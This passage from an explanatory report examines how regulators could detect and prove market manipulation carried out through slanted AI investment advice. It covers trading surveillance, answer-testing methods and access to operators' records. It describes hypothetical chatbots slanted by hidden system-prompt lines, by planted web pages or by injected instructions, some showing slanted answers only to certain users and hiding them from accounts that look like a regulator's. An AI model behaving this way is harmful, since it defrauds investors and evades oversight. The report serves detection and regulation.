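The FCA's response was cautious. On October 19, Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the regulator was incorporating six of the review's seven recommendations into its current work. She also asked providers of general-purpose AI for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" on financial answers, but set no deadline. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026), the FCA will not press for new legislation, and Rusu would rather clarify where the regulator's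 remit ends than just extend it.

Disclaimers address a real misunderstanding. EconoTimes reports that only 40% of the 5,026 consumers in an April FCA survey knew they would have no formal way to seek redress over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. But users who read that a chatbot is unregulated still don't learn from the notice that its operator owns the stock it recommends. Rusu's suggestion that major incident reports cover serious AI failures and near misses might help more, since it could require a regulated firm to report something like the engineer's discovery.

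| Service | US position | UK position |
|---|---|---|
| Free general chatbot lists cheap manufacturers | Operator has a good argument that it is not an adviser | Outside the FCA's remit, in the FCA's view |
| General chatbot recommends shares to suit a paying user's savings and goals | Unsettled, with a stronger case that the operator is an adviser | Outside in the FCA's view, which Fatchett disputes |
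| Broker's own assistant recommends a share to a customer | Broker must act in the customer's best interest | Regulated if it is a personal recommendation |
| Paid tool built to choose a customer's investments | Operator is normally an adviser | Probably inside the FCA's remit |

### What the EU AI Act covers

AI investment advice does not appear to be "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, although some papers describe it that way. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which carry duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. In finance, it lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not mention investment advice. The European Commission can add uses, but only within the areas already listed and on the basis of risks to health,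 safety or fundamental rights. It is not obvious that these risks include investment losses.

Article 5 of the Act may be more relevant. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, and the Act's introduction says that the company need not have intended the harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone designing them.

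The investment firm's app would break this ban only if its answers went beyond ordinary praise. The app might break it by inventing an order for the pump company and pressing anxious users to buy before the price rises. Listing only the company's real strengths probably would not break the ban, even if the firm made the same profit. A regulator would also have to show significant harm, which is harder to do when thousands of people each lose a small amount. The Market Abuse Regulation is therefore likely to matter more than the AI Act in most EU cases of this kind, particularly where the system's own trades send a misleading signal.

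## Looking for warning signs in trading records

A manipulation case often begins when someone notices unusual trading. In the pump company example, the records would show 2,000 people buying shares within a week, and one person who bought a month earlier and then sold. Many innocent events produce similar records, so a regulator has to know what its data contain and how often an alert is likely to be wrong.

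### What the US audit trail records

The largest set of US trading records is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which tracks orders in US-listed shares and options, and in shares that trade only off the exchanges. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that exchanges and brokers report when an order arrives, where they send it, and whether it is changed, cancelled or executed. The CAT links these reports into a history of each order. It does not cover futures, so a US version of the soda ash scheme would not appear in it.

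Each customer has an identification number that stays the same across brokers. If the employee bought the pump company's shares through three brokers, the CAT would show one buyer. It would show the employee's sister as a different customer, and it would not give either name. Since January 2026 the CAT has not had to hold names, addresses or birth years, so investigators must ask the brokers for them.

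They usually do this through an older system, the electronic blue sheets. The broker's reply covers only completed trades, but it includes the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer. The employer could be the most useful detail, because it might be the company that runs the chatbot. The SEC's register of large traders is unlikely to help, since people have to join it only if they trade two million shares or $20 million in a day, or ten times as much in a month.

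The CAT has cost far more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown so much. The CAT took in 154 trillion records in 2024, about ten times the original forecast. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, and in March the SEC approved further cuts. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes these as storing data for less time, doing less processing and reporting, and dropping functions that regulators rarely use. Shorter storage could hurt an investigation of AI advice, because a slanted prompt may be discovered only years later.

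The CAT's funding is changing too. After an appeals court struck down the previous arrangement in 2025, the SEC approved a two-year model that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT with money from Congress, as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The SEC would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, and firms would keep reporting substantially the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

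The proposal would therefore change little of what investigators can see, although their main database would depend on Congress for its budget. Losing the customer numbers would be much worse. A lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data in July strengthened calls to remove retail investors' identifiers from the CAT, according to Randall's *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026). If the customer numbers were also removed, the employee's purchases through three brokers would appear to come from three different people.

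### How an alert becomes a report

Exchanges and brokers do much of the first screening, but each has records of only some of the trading. If the 2,000 buyers are spread over twenty brokers, each broker has about 100 of them. An exchange has the orders that reach it but usually not the customers' names, and most US retail orders never reach an exchange. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers, can use the CAT to examine trading across all the brokers and exchanges.

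Suppose about 60 private investors buy the pump company's shares on a normal day, and the number typically varies by about 20. Surveillance software might raise an alert when the count exceeds 120, which is three times that variation above normal. The chatbot adds 400 buyers a day, which would set off the alert on the first day. An extra 400 buyers would not stand out among the many thousands who buy a giant company's shares.

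An analyst then looks for an ordinary reason, such as company results or a takeover rumour, and closes the alert if they find one. Otherwise a more senior reviewer examines who was trading, what they had done before, and whether any of the accounts share an address, a bank account or a device. At a broker or an exchange, the last step is to decide whether to tell the regulator.

In the EU, Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation makes that step compulsory, and the UK has kept the same duty. The duty applies to companies that run trading venues and to anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades. If they reasonably suspect manipulation or insider dealing, they must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) without delay. They don't need proof, and they must not warn the customer. An operator whose chatbot only answers questions does not arrange or execute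 trades, so it has no duty to report under Article 16, even if it can see from its logs that someone is planting material about a stock.

The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, and 679 of them concerned manipulation. Only 449 concerned share manipulation, fewer than nine a week for the whole UK. Firms also sent 302 "market observations", a less formal kind of report, and nearly 200 of those concerned manipulation, according to Financial Institutions News (2026). The 2018 total was higher, at 5,926 STORs, according to MoneyAge's *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019*.

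Of the other 3,127 STORs in 2025, all but three concerned insider dealing. This may help in a case about AI advice, because an employee who buys shortly before the price jumps looks much like an insider dealer. A broker could report the employee without suspecting that a chatbot was involved.

Over 70% of the FCA's market abuse investigations start from STORs, according to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*. But few reports lead to a formal investigation. The FCA's *Enforcement data* lists three new operations in its markets category in the year to March 2026, and 22 still open at the end of that year. A report that does not lead to an investigation is not necessarily a false alarm, because several firms may report the same trades and the FCA can use a report as intelligence without opening a case.

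### How regulators use AI to screen trades

The SEC set up an AI Task Force in August 2025 and lists detecting possible fraud among its intended uses of AI. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), the SEC's chairman says that an algorithm may find an anomaly but cannot "weigh credibility or assess intent". Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* reports that he also ruled out algorithmic detection as the sole basis for an enforcement action. The list of uses does not show how many of the tools' alerts turn out to be right, which an outsider would need to know to judge them.

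In at least one public case, the SEC has said that CAT data helped its staff uncover a trading scheme. In December 2022 it charged Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager, and Alan Williams with trading ahead of the manager's orders and making at least $47 million. The records contained both parts of the pattern, Williams's trades and the large orders that followed.

The FCA has asked outside developers for ideas. Its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective Report 2024 to 2025* lists a demonstration day for a Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint, where teams build and show prototypes. In the EU, national regulators receive the STORs and do most of the screening, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) mainly coordinates them.

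Researchers working with one of those regulators, Italy's Consob, have published a method that could be adapted to AI advice. They applied machine learning to trading in Italian shares around takeover bids. One part looked for investors whose trading suddenly departed from their own history and from that of similar investors. The other looked for small groups that bought in step before the bid. Both searches can be centred on the date the takeover was announced. The equivalent date for a slanted chatbot is when its answers changed, which may be known only to the operator.

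A system that learns from past cases has no examples of this scheme to train on, because no regulator appears to have proved that slanted AI advice moved a share price. Software trained on older schemes might still catch an insider who buys early and sells as the price rises, since those schemes used the same trading pattern.

### Four signs and their innocent explanations

The easiest sign to find is a surge of small accounts buying the same stock on a day without news. A popular video, honest AI advice, or a place on a broker's list of top movers could also cause such a surge. Barber and colleagues found that a list of this kind drew in buyers on Robinhood. Regulators would also find it hard to be sure that there was no news, because the company may have published a routine filing that no journalist covered but that a chatbot found in a web search.

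A few linked accounts may have built up positions before the surge. Suppose the employee and two relatives bought $200,000 of the pump company's shares over the previous month. Their purchases would be about 5% of the month's trading, too little to attract attention at the time, though an investigator looking back could find them. But the purchases could be innocent, since relatives often share a financial adviser or talk about their investments. They may also have decided that the company was cheap for the same reasons the chatbot later gave.

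Those accounts may then sell while many others are buying. Selling during a surge isn't suspicious by itself, because every purchase needs a seller. It becomes suspicious when the sellers bought shortly before, although someone whose shares have risen 20% in a month might sensibly take the profit. The CAT can help a little, because it shows when each customer placed the order to sell. A sell order placed on the day of purchase, at a price 20% higher, fits an ordinary investor's plan better than one placed minutes after the crowd started buying, although a careful manipulator could also place an order in advance.

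The price may also fall back when the buying stops. But prices raised by honest enthusiasm can fall back too, as they did after many of Jim Cramer's television recommendations, and in a thinly traded stock almost any burst of buying loses some of its effect as sellers arrive. A reversal comes too late to protect people who bought at the top, and it may not come at all if the company happens to announce good results.

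All four signs together would justify an investigation, but they would not show that anyone had used AI advice to manipulate the market. A pump-and-dump scheme run through a private chat group leaves the same trading records. So does an employee who reads a chatbot's logs and buys before its honest answers lead other people to buy.

### Why spoofing is easier to find

The evidence of spoofing is in a trader's orders. Someone who wants to sell 500 shares at a better price might place orders to buy 20,000, wait for other traders to raise their bids, sell the 500, and cancel the 20,000 a fraction of a second later. A trader who does this once may have changed their mind, but doing it several hundred times in a week, always on the side that helps them, is strong evidence that they never intended the large orders to execute. The SEC notes that investigators use the CAT for these cases because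 the blue sheets don't include cancelled orders.

A scheme based on AI advice doesn't need cancelled orders. The 2,000 users buy shares they want and keep them, and the employee makes a real purchase and a real sale. Each trade looks lawful on its own because the deception happened in conversations that the market's records don't include. The CAT's detailed history of each order is therefore less useful than its customer ID numbers, which can show who bought early.

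### The false-alarm problem

Innocent explanations matter so much because manipulation is rare. Suppose a regulator screens 4,000 stocks on 250 trading days, or a million stock-days a year, and manipulation affects one in 10,000 of them. That makes 100 real cases. A screen that catches 90% of them finds 90. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent stock-days, it raises 9,999 false alerts:

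share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

There are 111 false alerts for every real one. If each alert takes two hours to review, the work would keep about ten analysts busy all year, and they would quickly come to expect alerts to be false.

Now suppose the regulator also requires a second sign that appears in 90% of real cases and 1% of innocent ones. If the two signs are independent, 81 real cases pass both tests, along with about 100 of the 9,999 false alerts. That leaves about 180 alerts, nearly half of them real, which one analyst could review in about nine weeks. However, the regulator now misses 19 real cases instead of 10.

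| Screen | Real cases caught, out of 100 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent signs | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Two signs, where 20% of the false alerts also show the second | 81 | 2,000 | 4% |
| Three independent signs | 73 | 1 | 99% |

Most of the improvement disappears if the signs tend to occur together for innocent reasons. A later reversal adds little to the evidence from a surge of buying, because a popular video can cause both. Early buying by linked accounts adds more, because a video published today cannot have made three relatives buy shares last month. Once the regulator has found the early buyers, their sales during the surge add less, because many investors sell some of their shares after a quick profit.

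These figures depend on a guess about how common manipulation is. If it affected one stock-day in 100,000, the pair of independent signs would catch about eight real cases and raise 100 false alerts, so 7% of alerts would be real. A regulator can raise that share by looking where manipulation is more likely. If 80 of the original 100 cases were in the 100,000 stock-days of the smallest companies, a single sign used only there would catch 72 of them and raise about 1,000 false alerts. Almost 7% of its alerts would be real, compared with 0.9% across the whole market, but it would miss every case among larger companies.

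### Why the investor bought

Trading records don't contain the investor's reason for buying, so screening them cannot recover it. The CAT records the time, price, size and customer number of an order. EU rules go slightly further by requiring investment firms to identify the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision. But someone who reads a chatbot's answer and then taps "buy" in a broker's app leaves the same record as someone who got the idea from a newspaper.

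AI agents are a partial exception. Robinhood can count how many of the orders for a stock came from agents, because agents trade from separate accounts. It still can't tell from the orders what an agent had read or why it chose the company being pumped.

The regulator could get the names of a few hundred buyers from their brokers and write to ask where they heard of the company, though some will have forgotten and others will have deleted their chats. If many of them name the same chatbot, the regulator can ask it the questions those buyers asked and see whether it still recommends the stock.

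## Testing what an AI system tells investors

The chatbot's answers vary, so asking it the buyers' questions once would prove little. The regulator needs many answers and a baseline to compare them with.

### Running the test

Testers should use questions that people really ask. The best source is the buyers' own chats, followed by search data. The consumer group Which? used search trends to choose 15 common personal finance questions, then put them to the free versions of five AI tools. A test about the pump company needs both direct questions, such as "Should I buy shares in this company?", and open ones, such as "Which small manufacturers look promising?", which show how often the chatbot mentions the company unprompted.

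The regulator then writes several wordings of each question and adds details about the investor, such as age, savings and attitude to risk. It asks in each language the buyers use, because planted pages in German might affect only the German answers. It also repeats each question and spreads the questions over several days, so that one day's news doesn't dominate. Five investor profiles, six wordings and 13 repeats make 390 answers for each question, and a second language doubles that.

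Testers should ask each question in a new conversation in the app that the public uses. Software that connects directly to the model usually bypasses the app's system prompt, where an employee might have hidden the slant.

Chatbots often hedge, so someone also has to decide which answers count as "buy". The FCA's *Money Talks* (2025), on two pilots that used LLMs for consumer guidance, concludes that testing the outputs thoroughly requires both human experts and automated evaluation. Software could label every answer, and experts could check a sample with the company names hidden.

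There may be good reasons for a chatbot to say "buy" in 60% of its answers about the pump company, so the regulator needs something to compare that figure with. With a comparison, the regulator doesn't have to decide what the right advice would be. *Same Person, Different Advice* relies on the same idea, that a person's advice shouldn't change much if their circumstances and preferences haven't changed.

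The most useful comparison is with similar stocks. Suppose the share of answers that recommend buying the pump company's stock has risen from 50% to 60% in a month, while the share for ten other small manufacturers has risen from 50% to 58%. Only two points of the rise are specific to the pump company. Comparing chatbots helps to show whether an insider or an outsider is responsible, because planted pages can affect every chatbot that searches the web, while a secret edit to one system prompt affects only the products that use it.

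A regulator can compare an AI system's current answers with its old ones only if someone saved the old ones. The archive used in *AI managed household portfolios* covers ChatGPT 5.0 and 5.2, but it consists of recommended portfolios, so it would probably contain little about a tiny manufacturer. A regulator would therefore have to start its own archive before it had a suspect.

Finally, the regulator should record the sources that the AI cites and save copies of the pages, since they may later change or disappear. It should also check that the pages support the answer. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) describes a chatbot that used the financial accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German company, to assess Amadeus IT Group, a Spanish travel technology company. It also reports that a chatbot consulted dozens of sources for one request and only two for a comparable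 one. If the app allows it, the regulator can repeat the questions with web search turned off. A sharp fall in buy recommendations would suggest that the retrieved pages were influencing them.

### How a role changes the verdict

Many people begin by giving the chatbot a role, such as "act as a cautious financial adviser". In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much the role matters, using 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from S&P 500 companies. They gave 12 freely downloadable models eight passages from each report and asked for two scores from −1 (bad for the stock) to +1 (good). One score could reflect the role. They told the models that the other must be a neutral reading of the evidence and must not depend on the user.

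The neutral score still shifted, by an average of 0.20 for the four roles with the strongest effects. The shift ranged from 0.02 in one of Google's Gemma models to 0.40 in a small Llama model.

Part of the shift came from the role's influence on which passages the model received. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the short-seller role drew 21% of its passages from the sections on risk, compared with 14% for a neutral analyst. When every role got identical passages, 69% of the shift remained on average, so most of the effect came from how the models interpreted the evidence.

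Coca-Cola's quarterly report of October 2023 is an extreme example, which the researchers chose because it produced the widest gap between two of the roles. The report shows $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion or more. The model was allowed to fit its recommendation to its role, but its neutral score was not supposed to depend on the role. As an investor looking for high-quality companies to hold, the model gave a neutral score of +0.20 and recommended buying. As an activist short seller, it scored the same passages −0.30 and recommended selling.

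A regulator that used only one of these prompts could conclude that the model was biased for or against Coca-Cola, depending on the prompt. Changing the role between two rounds of testing could also make a chatbot look manipulated when it wasn't. The regulator should therefore test several roles and keep the same mix in every comparison. The everyday retail investor is a sensible role to start with, because it moved the neutral score by only −0.11 to +0.03.

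None of the 12 models was a consumer chatbot, so the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Gemini may differ. The effect could be larger for the pump company. In DeepSeek-V3.1, describing the investor's outlook as a user profile instead of a role removed most of the shift, but what remained was two to four times as large for companies worth under $10 billion as for those worth over $50 billion.

### How many answers are enough

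Suppose the regulator wants to know whether the share of buy answers has risen. It might accept a 5% significance level, which means a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. It might also want 80% power, which means detecting a real change of a given size four times out of five. If p₁ is the old share and p₂ the new one, it needs about this many answers from each period:

answers in each group = 7.85 × (p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

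The 7.85 is the square of the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. For a rise from 50% to 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or 385. Slightly more cautious versions give about 390. For a rise from 50% to 52%, the formula gives about 9,800, because detecting a change one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many answers.

| Rise in buy answers | Answers in each group, one stock | Answers in each group, if testing 4,000 stocks |
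|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 390 | 1,300 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 | 5,400 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 34,000 |

The last column corrects for testing thousands of stocks at once. Even if nobody has slanted the AI's advice, a test at the 5% level flags about 200 of 4,000 stocks. Dividing the 5% threshold by 4,000 keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the test then needs over three times as many answers per stock. The regulator would have to collect more than ten million answers in total to find ten-point rises.

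Retesting only the flagged stocks with fresh answers takes less work. A second 5% test would cut the 200 false alarms to about ten, and a third would usually leave one or none. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real slant, the chance that all three detect it is only 51%, so the later rounds should use bigger samples. The regulator could also test only the stocks that its trading screens have already flagged.

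These figures assume that every answer is independent, but 13 answers to the same question tend to agree. In Trabelsi and colleagues' 275 investment lists, the confidence interval for how often AI appeared was about as wide as 55 independent answers would give. At that ratio, a regulator that needs 390 independent answers might have to collect nearly 2,000. New wordings and investor profiles would add more information than repeating the same questions.

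The number of answers the regulator saved before the suspected change also limits what it can detect. With only 100 saved answers, it could not reliably detect a rise of less than about 14 percentage points, however many new answers it collected.

A small slant can therefore escape tests of answers alone, but it may also have little effect on the price. Suppose 10,000 people a day ask about the invented stock that trades $20 million, and the share of answers recommending it rises by two percentage points. That makes 200 extra recommendations. If 5% of the people who receive them buy $1,000 each, they buy $10,000 of stock in total, and the square-root rule predicts a price rise of about 0.09%.

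Open questions pose a different problem, because the company may rarely appear in the answers. In the earlier example, planted pages got the pump company into 400 of 500,000 daily answers, or 0.08%. A regulator asking a random sample of users' questions would need about 3,700 answers for a 95% chance of seeing the company at least once. Asking about small manufacturers would work better, because the planted pages are most likely to appear in those answers.

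### What regulators have tested

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work for Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, tested chatbots on investment questions. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they started new conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. They asked each chatbot to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index by how likely each was to beat the market. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the five highest-scoring stocks and selling short the five lowest.

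When the researchers asked a simple question, the strategy beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average rose to 2.24% when they gave detailed instructions about which financial measures to use, and to 3.04% when they also reviewed the answers and had the chatbots correct their mistakes. Ten months is a short period for judging investment returns, and some of the corrected conversations continued after the first trading day, when the researchers could have seen early price moves. Still, a regulator that tested only the detailed prompt would have formed a much more favorable impression of the advice than an ordinary user would.

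Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also found that identical prompts sometimes produced different scores, and that one chatbot gave every bank a default score of 0.85. They don't report how often such errors occurred, but say newer versions made fewer.

The test was designed to measure the quality of the advice, so it is weak evidence about whether the advice was slanted. Each chatbot gave only ten monthly scores per stock, far too few to detect a small slant, and the test covered only large companies. Even the "simple" prompt told the chatbot to act as a financial manager, which may itself have changed the scores.

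Outside finance, the Dutch data regulator tested chatbots on voting advice before the October 2025 election. They recommended one of two parties in 56% of cases, although 15 parties held seats in parliament, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). As with stocks that a chatbot recommends often, this concentration alone doesn't prove a slant. The tester also has to know which party best matched each voter.

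A test can also look at how a chatbot treats the customer, since a regulator that counted only buy and sell recommendations would miss a chatbot that pressed anxious users to act quickly. *Study finds major AI systems frequently violate EU law* (NL Times, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam institute Aithos, which is not a regulator, tested 12 AI models against legal requirements and found frequent violations, including manipulation of customers in financial advice.

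### What outside testing misses

A new test account lacks the years of conversations that a real user's assistant may remember. It also wouldn't contain an instruction planted through a "summarise" button. In Asaad and colleagues' study, presenting an investor's fear of losses as a profile from past chats moved the neutral score less than the short-seller role did. The median reduction was 73%, so some effect remained. Volunteers could share answers from their own accounts, but they might not be typical of the chatbot's users.

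An insider could also target the slanted answers at certain users, such as those who have mentioned large savings, and might exclude accounts that look like a regulator's. Volkswagen did something similar with software that detected emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during those tests.

A third gap is that testing the current system may not reveal what earlier versions told investors. If the employee removed the line about the pump company from the system prompt last month, today's answers will show no sign of it. The operator may also have replaced the whole model since then, and outsiders usually can't run a withdrawn version.

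The company's own records could fill these gaps.

| Record | What it could show about the pump company |
|---|---|
| Answer logs | How many users received the recommendation, which users they were, and when |
| Version histories | Which model was running each day, and whether the recommendations began with a new one |
| Changes to instructions and sources | Who edited the system prompt or the list of sources, and what it said before |
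| Payments for placement | Whether the company or one of its shareholders paid for the mentions |
| Staff trading | Whether anyone with access bought the shares before the answers changed |

With complete logs, the regulator can count the recommendations instead of estimating them from a sample. If 10,000 people a day asked about a stock, one day of logs from before the change and one day from after would be enough to detect the two-point slant.

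The records may be spread over several companies. If an app runs on another developer's model, the app's operator has the system prompt and the developer has the model's version history. *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from the Dutch markets regulator (AFM), warns of weak audit trails and limited transparency from outside suppliers. The warning concerns trading firms, but the problem would be much the same for apps that advise investors.

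### Who can demand the records

In the US, once the SEC has opened a formal investigation, it can subpoena documents from anyone, including an operator it doesn't regulate. If the operator refuses, the SEC has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Subpoenas work well for getting old prompts, contracts and payment records, which are the operator's own business records. The SEC can get employees' trading records from their brokers.

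Users' chats are harder to obtain. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services can give the government the contents of customers' messages. It often requires a criminal search warrant, which the SEC cannot obtain. Whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot is unclear. The SEC could ask users for their own copies, or criminal prosecutors could seek a warrant.

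The FCA can appoint investigators when it suspects market abuse, and they can require anyone with relevant information to provide it. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation obliges member states to give their regulators similar powers. If the operator is abroad, a regulator usually needs help from its counterpart there, which takes time.

All of these powers depend on an investigation or a specific inquiry. US and UK regulators can routinely inspect the records of the brokers and advisers they supervise, but they do not supervise most operators of general chatbots. A regulator might therefore be unable to get an operator's logs because the evidence it needs to establish a suspicion is in those logs.

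By then the logs may no longer exist. US brokers generally have to keep business communications for three years, and advisers must keep most required records for five. No comparable financial rule requires operators of general chatbots to keep answers or old prompts. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but AI investment advice does not appear to count as high-risk.

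Operators otherwise decide for themselves how long to keep chats. Under the policies they published in 2025, OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, and Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. A regulator that suspects manipulation should therefore ask the operator to preserve records immediately, even before it knows which ones it needs.

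### Privacy objections and possible answers

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a regulator that requested every chat mentioning a stock would receive some of these details. Most of the users would be victims or bystanders. Keeping chats for longer also gives hackers more to steal and conflicts with the principle in EU and UK data protection law that companies should keep personal data no longer than necessary.

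A federal court in New York has already considered some of these objections in a copyright case. In May 2025 it ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost none of them were relevant to the case. The court decided that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the chats protected users well enough.

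Removing names does not always keep users anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches.

A regulator can reduce the risk by asking for less data. To investigate the pump company, it could begin with daily counts of the answers that recommended the company's shares, broken down by model version and cited source. It would need individual chats only if the counts jumped, and then only the passages about the company. Operators could keep the counts for years while deleting the conversations on their usual schedule.

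This approach relies on the operator, which may be a suspect, to do the counting. To check the counts, the regulator could ask the system several hundred questions from ordinary-looking accounts, save the answers, and later require the operator to produce the matching log entries. Missing or altered entries would justify a demand for the full logs. This check covers only the period after the regulator starts asking questions, so it can't verify the records of a scheme that has already ended.

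## Linking a price move to AI advice

To attribute a price move to AI advice, regulators would have to show that the AI recommended the stock, that people bought because of the recommendation, and that their buying raised the price. Complete logs of the AI's answers might show that 10,000 people received the recommendation, but not whether any of them acted on it. Brokerage records might show that 500 of them bought, but some may have already decided to. Even if all 500 bought because of the recommendation, a takeover rumour on the same day could account for most of the rise.

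### Four other explanations

AI recommendations and investors' purchases may rise together without either causing the other, because both respond to the same news. Suppose the pump company announces a large order at 8 a.m. The chatbot retrieves the announcement and starts recommending the stock, while people who read the news themselves start buying it. An investigator can check whether investors who never used the chatbot bought at a similar rate, and whether the buying began before the first recommendation.

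A rise that later fades is a further clue, but a weak one, because part of the effect of ordinary trading fades too. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) separates the lasting and temporary effects of trades on Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Across 6,223 yes-or-no markets, a typical burst of trading moved the price by about 0.15 percentage points permanently and 0.18 temporarily.

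The AI may also have recommended the stock because its price had already risen, as chatbots often do. A daily archive of the chatbot's answers would show which came first. If the price jumped on Tuesday and the chatbot began naming the company on Wednesday, its advice can't have started the rise, though it may have prolonged it. A weekly archive would not show that order.

Social media may have spread the same tip. Someone who has seen a video about the pump company might ask a chatbot for a second opinion before buying, and the chat would then contain a recommendation that only confirmed a decision the user had already made. The question "Is this company a good buy?" suggests that the user had already heard of it, while "Which small manufacturers look promising?" doesn't. The investigator can also look for the earliest post, but may find nothing if the tip spread in a private chat group.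 Sometimes the chatbot and social media both contribute, for example when a screenshot of the chatbot's answer spreads online and people who never used the chatbot buy the stock.

Finally, professionals may have traded ahead of the chatbot's users. A fund that asks the chatbot common questions every morning can guess what its users will buy, buy first, and sell to them an hour later. The CAT would show these trades. If professionals did most of the early buying, the users' purchases explain less of the rise. But the advice would still be an indirect cause if the professionals bought only because they expected users to buy.

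### How an event study works

An event study measures how far a stock's return departs from the return expected from the market's movement and the stock's history. The following example assumes a stock with a daily volatility of 4%.

1. Choose the event day using evidence other than the price, such as the date when the chatbot's answers changed. Choosing a day because the price jumped almost guarantees an impressive result.
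2. Compare the stock's returns with the market's over, say, the previous 120 trading days. Suppose the stock usually gains 0.05% when the market is flat, plus 1.2% for every 1% that the market rises.
3. Predict the return on the event day. If the market rose 0.5%, the prediction is 0.05% + 1.2 × 0.5%, or 0.65%.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual return. If the stock rose 2.65%, the difference, called the abnormal return, is 2%.
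5. Divide the abnormal return by its usual daily variation, which is close to 4% here because most of a small stock's movement is its own. The result is 0.5, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is 1.96.

An abnormal return of 2% is common for this stock, whose return differs from the prediction by at least that much on about six days in ten. The abnormal return would have to exceed 7.8% to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.6% effect estimated for the $20 million stock is far too small to detect in one day. A one-day study would flag it about 5.3% of the time, compared with 5% if there were no effect.

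Averaging many events makes the random movements partly cancel. The number needed for 80% power is:

events needed = 7.85 × (daily volatility ÷ effect)²

| True effect on the price | Comparable events needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6% (0.63% before rounding) | 314 |
| 2% | 32 |
| 4% | 8 |
| 11.2% | 1 |

So a regulator may be able to prove that a campaign across many stocks moved prices even if it couldn't prove this for any one of them. If someone slants a chatbot towards a different small company every week for eight months, the regulator has more than 32 events. The average abnormal return would have a standard error of about 0.7%, small enough to detect a 2% effect. The SEC's 31-stock case against Steven Gallagher shows that courts can handle cases of this size.

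The regulator has to include every stock the scheme promoted, even those that fell. The events must also be reasonably independent. Thirty-two chip companies recommended on the same day are closer to one event than to 32, because a single piece of industry news would move them all. Recommending one stock for 32 days is not much better, since most of the rise may come on the first day.

Knowing the time of the advice to the minute would help more. The example stock typically moves about 0.8% over 15 minutes. If the whole 0.63% effect arrived in that time, about a dozen events would be enough to detect it, instead of 314. This method suits a tweet or a television tip better than a chatbot, whose users ask questions throughout the day. It could also suit AI agents that all trade when the market opens.

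Studies of single companies also exaggerate the effects they find. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, attribute this to low statistical power combined with the effects of other news, which can't be averaged out in a single case. If the true effect on the example stock is 2%, a one-day study finds a significant rise only when the abnormal return exceeds 7.8%, which is more than 3.9 times the true effect. *Bias-Corrected Estimation of Price Impact in Securities Litigation* (Dove, Heath and Heaton, 2019) offers a correction. The standard test can also produce false positives, especially in turbulent markets, because very large daily moves are more common than it assumes (EventStudyTools, *Correct Use of Event Studies in Securities Litigation*).

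*The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* (Fisch, Gelbach and Klick, 2018) explains that an event study can do little to separate the price effects of news released at the same time. A manipulator could exploit this by changing a chatbot's answers about a company on the day the company publishes its results.

### Better evidence for a single stock

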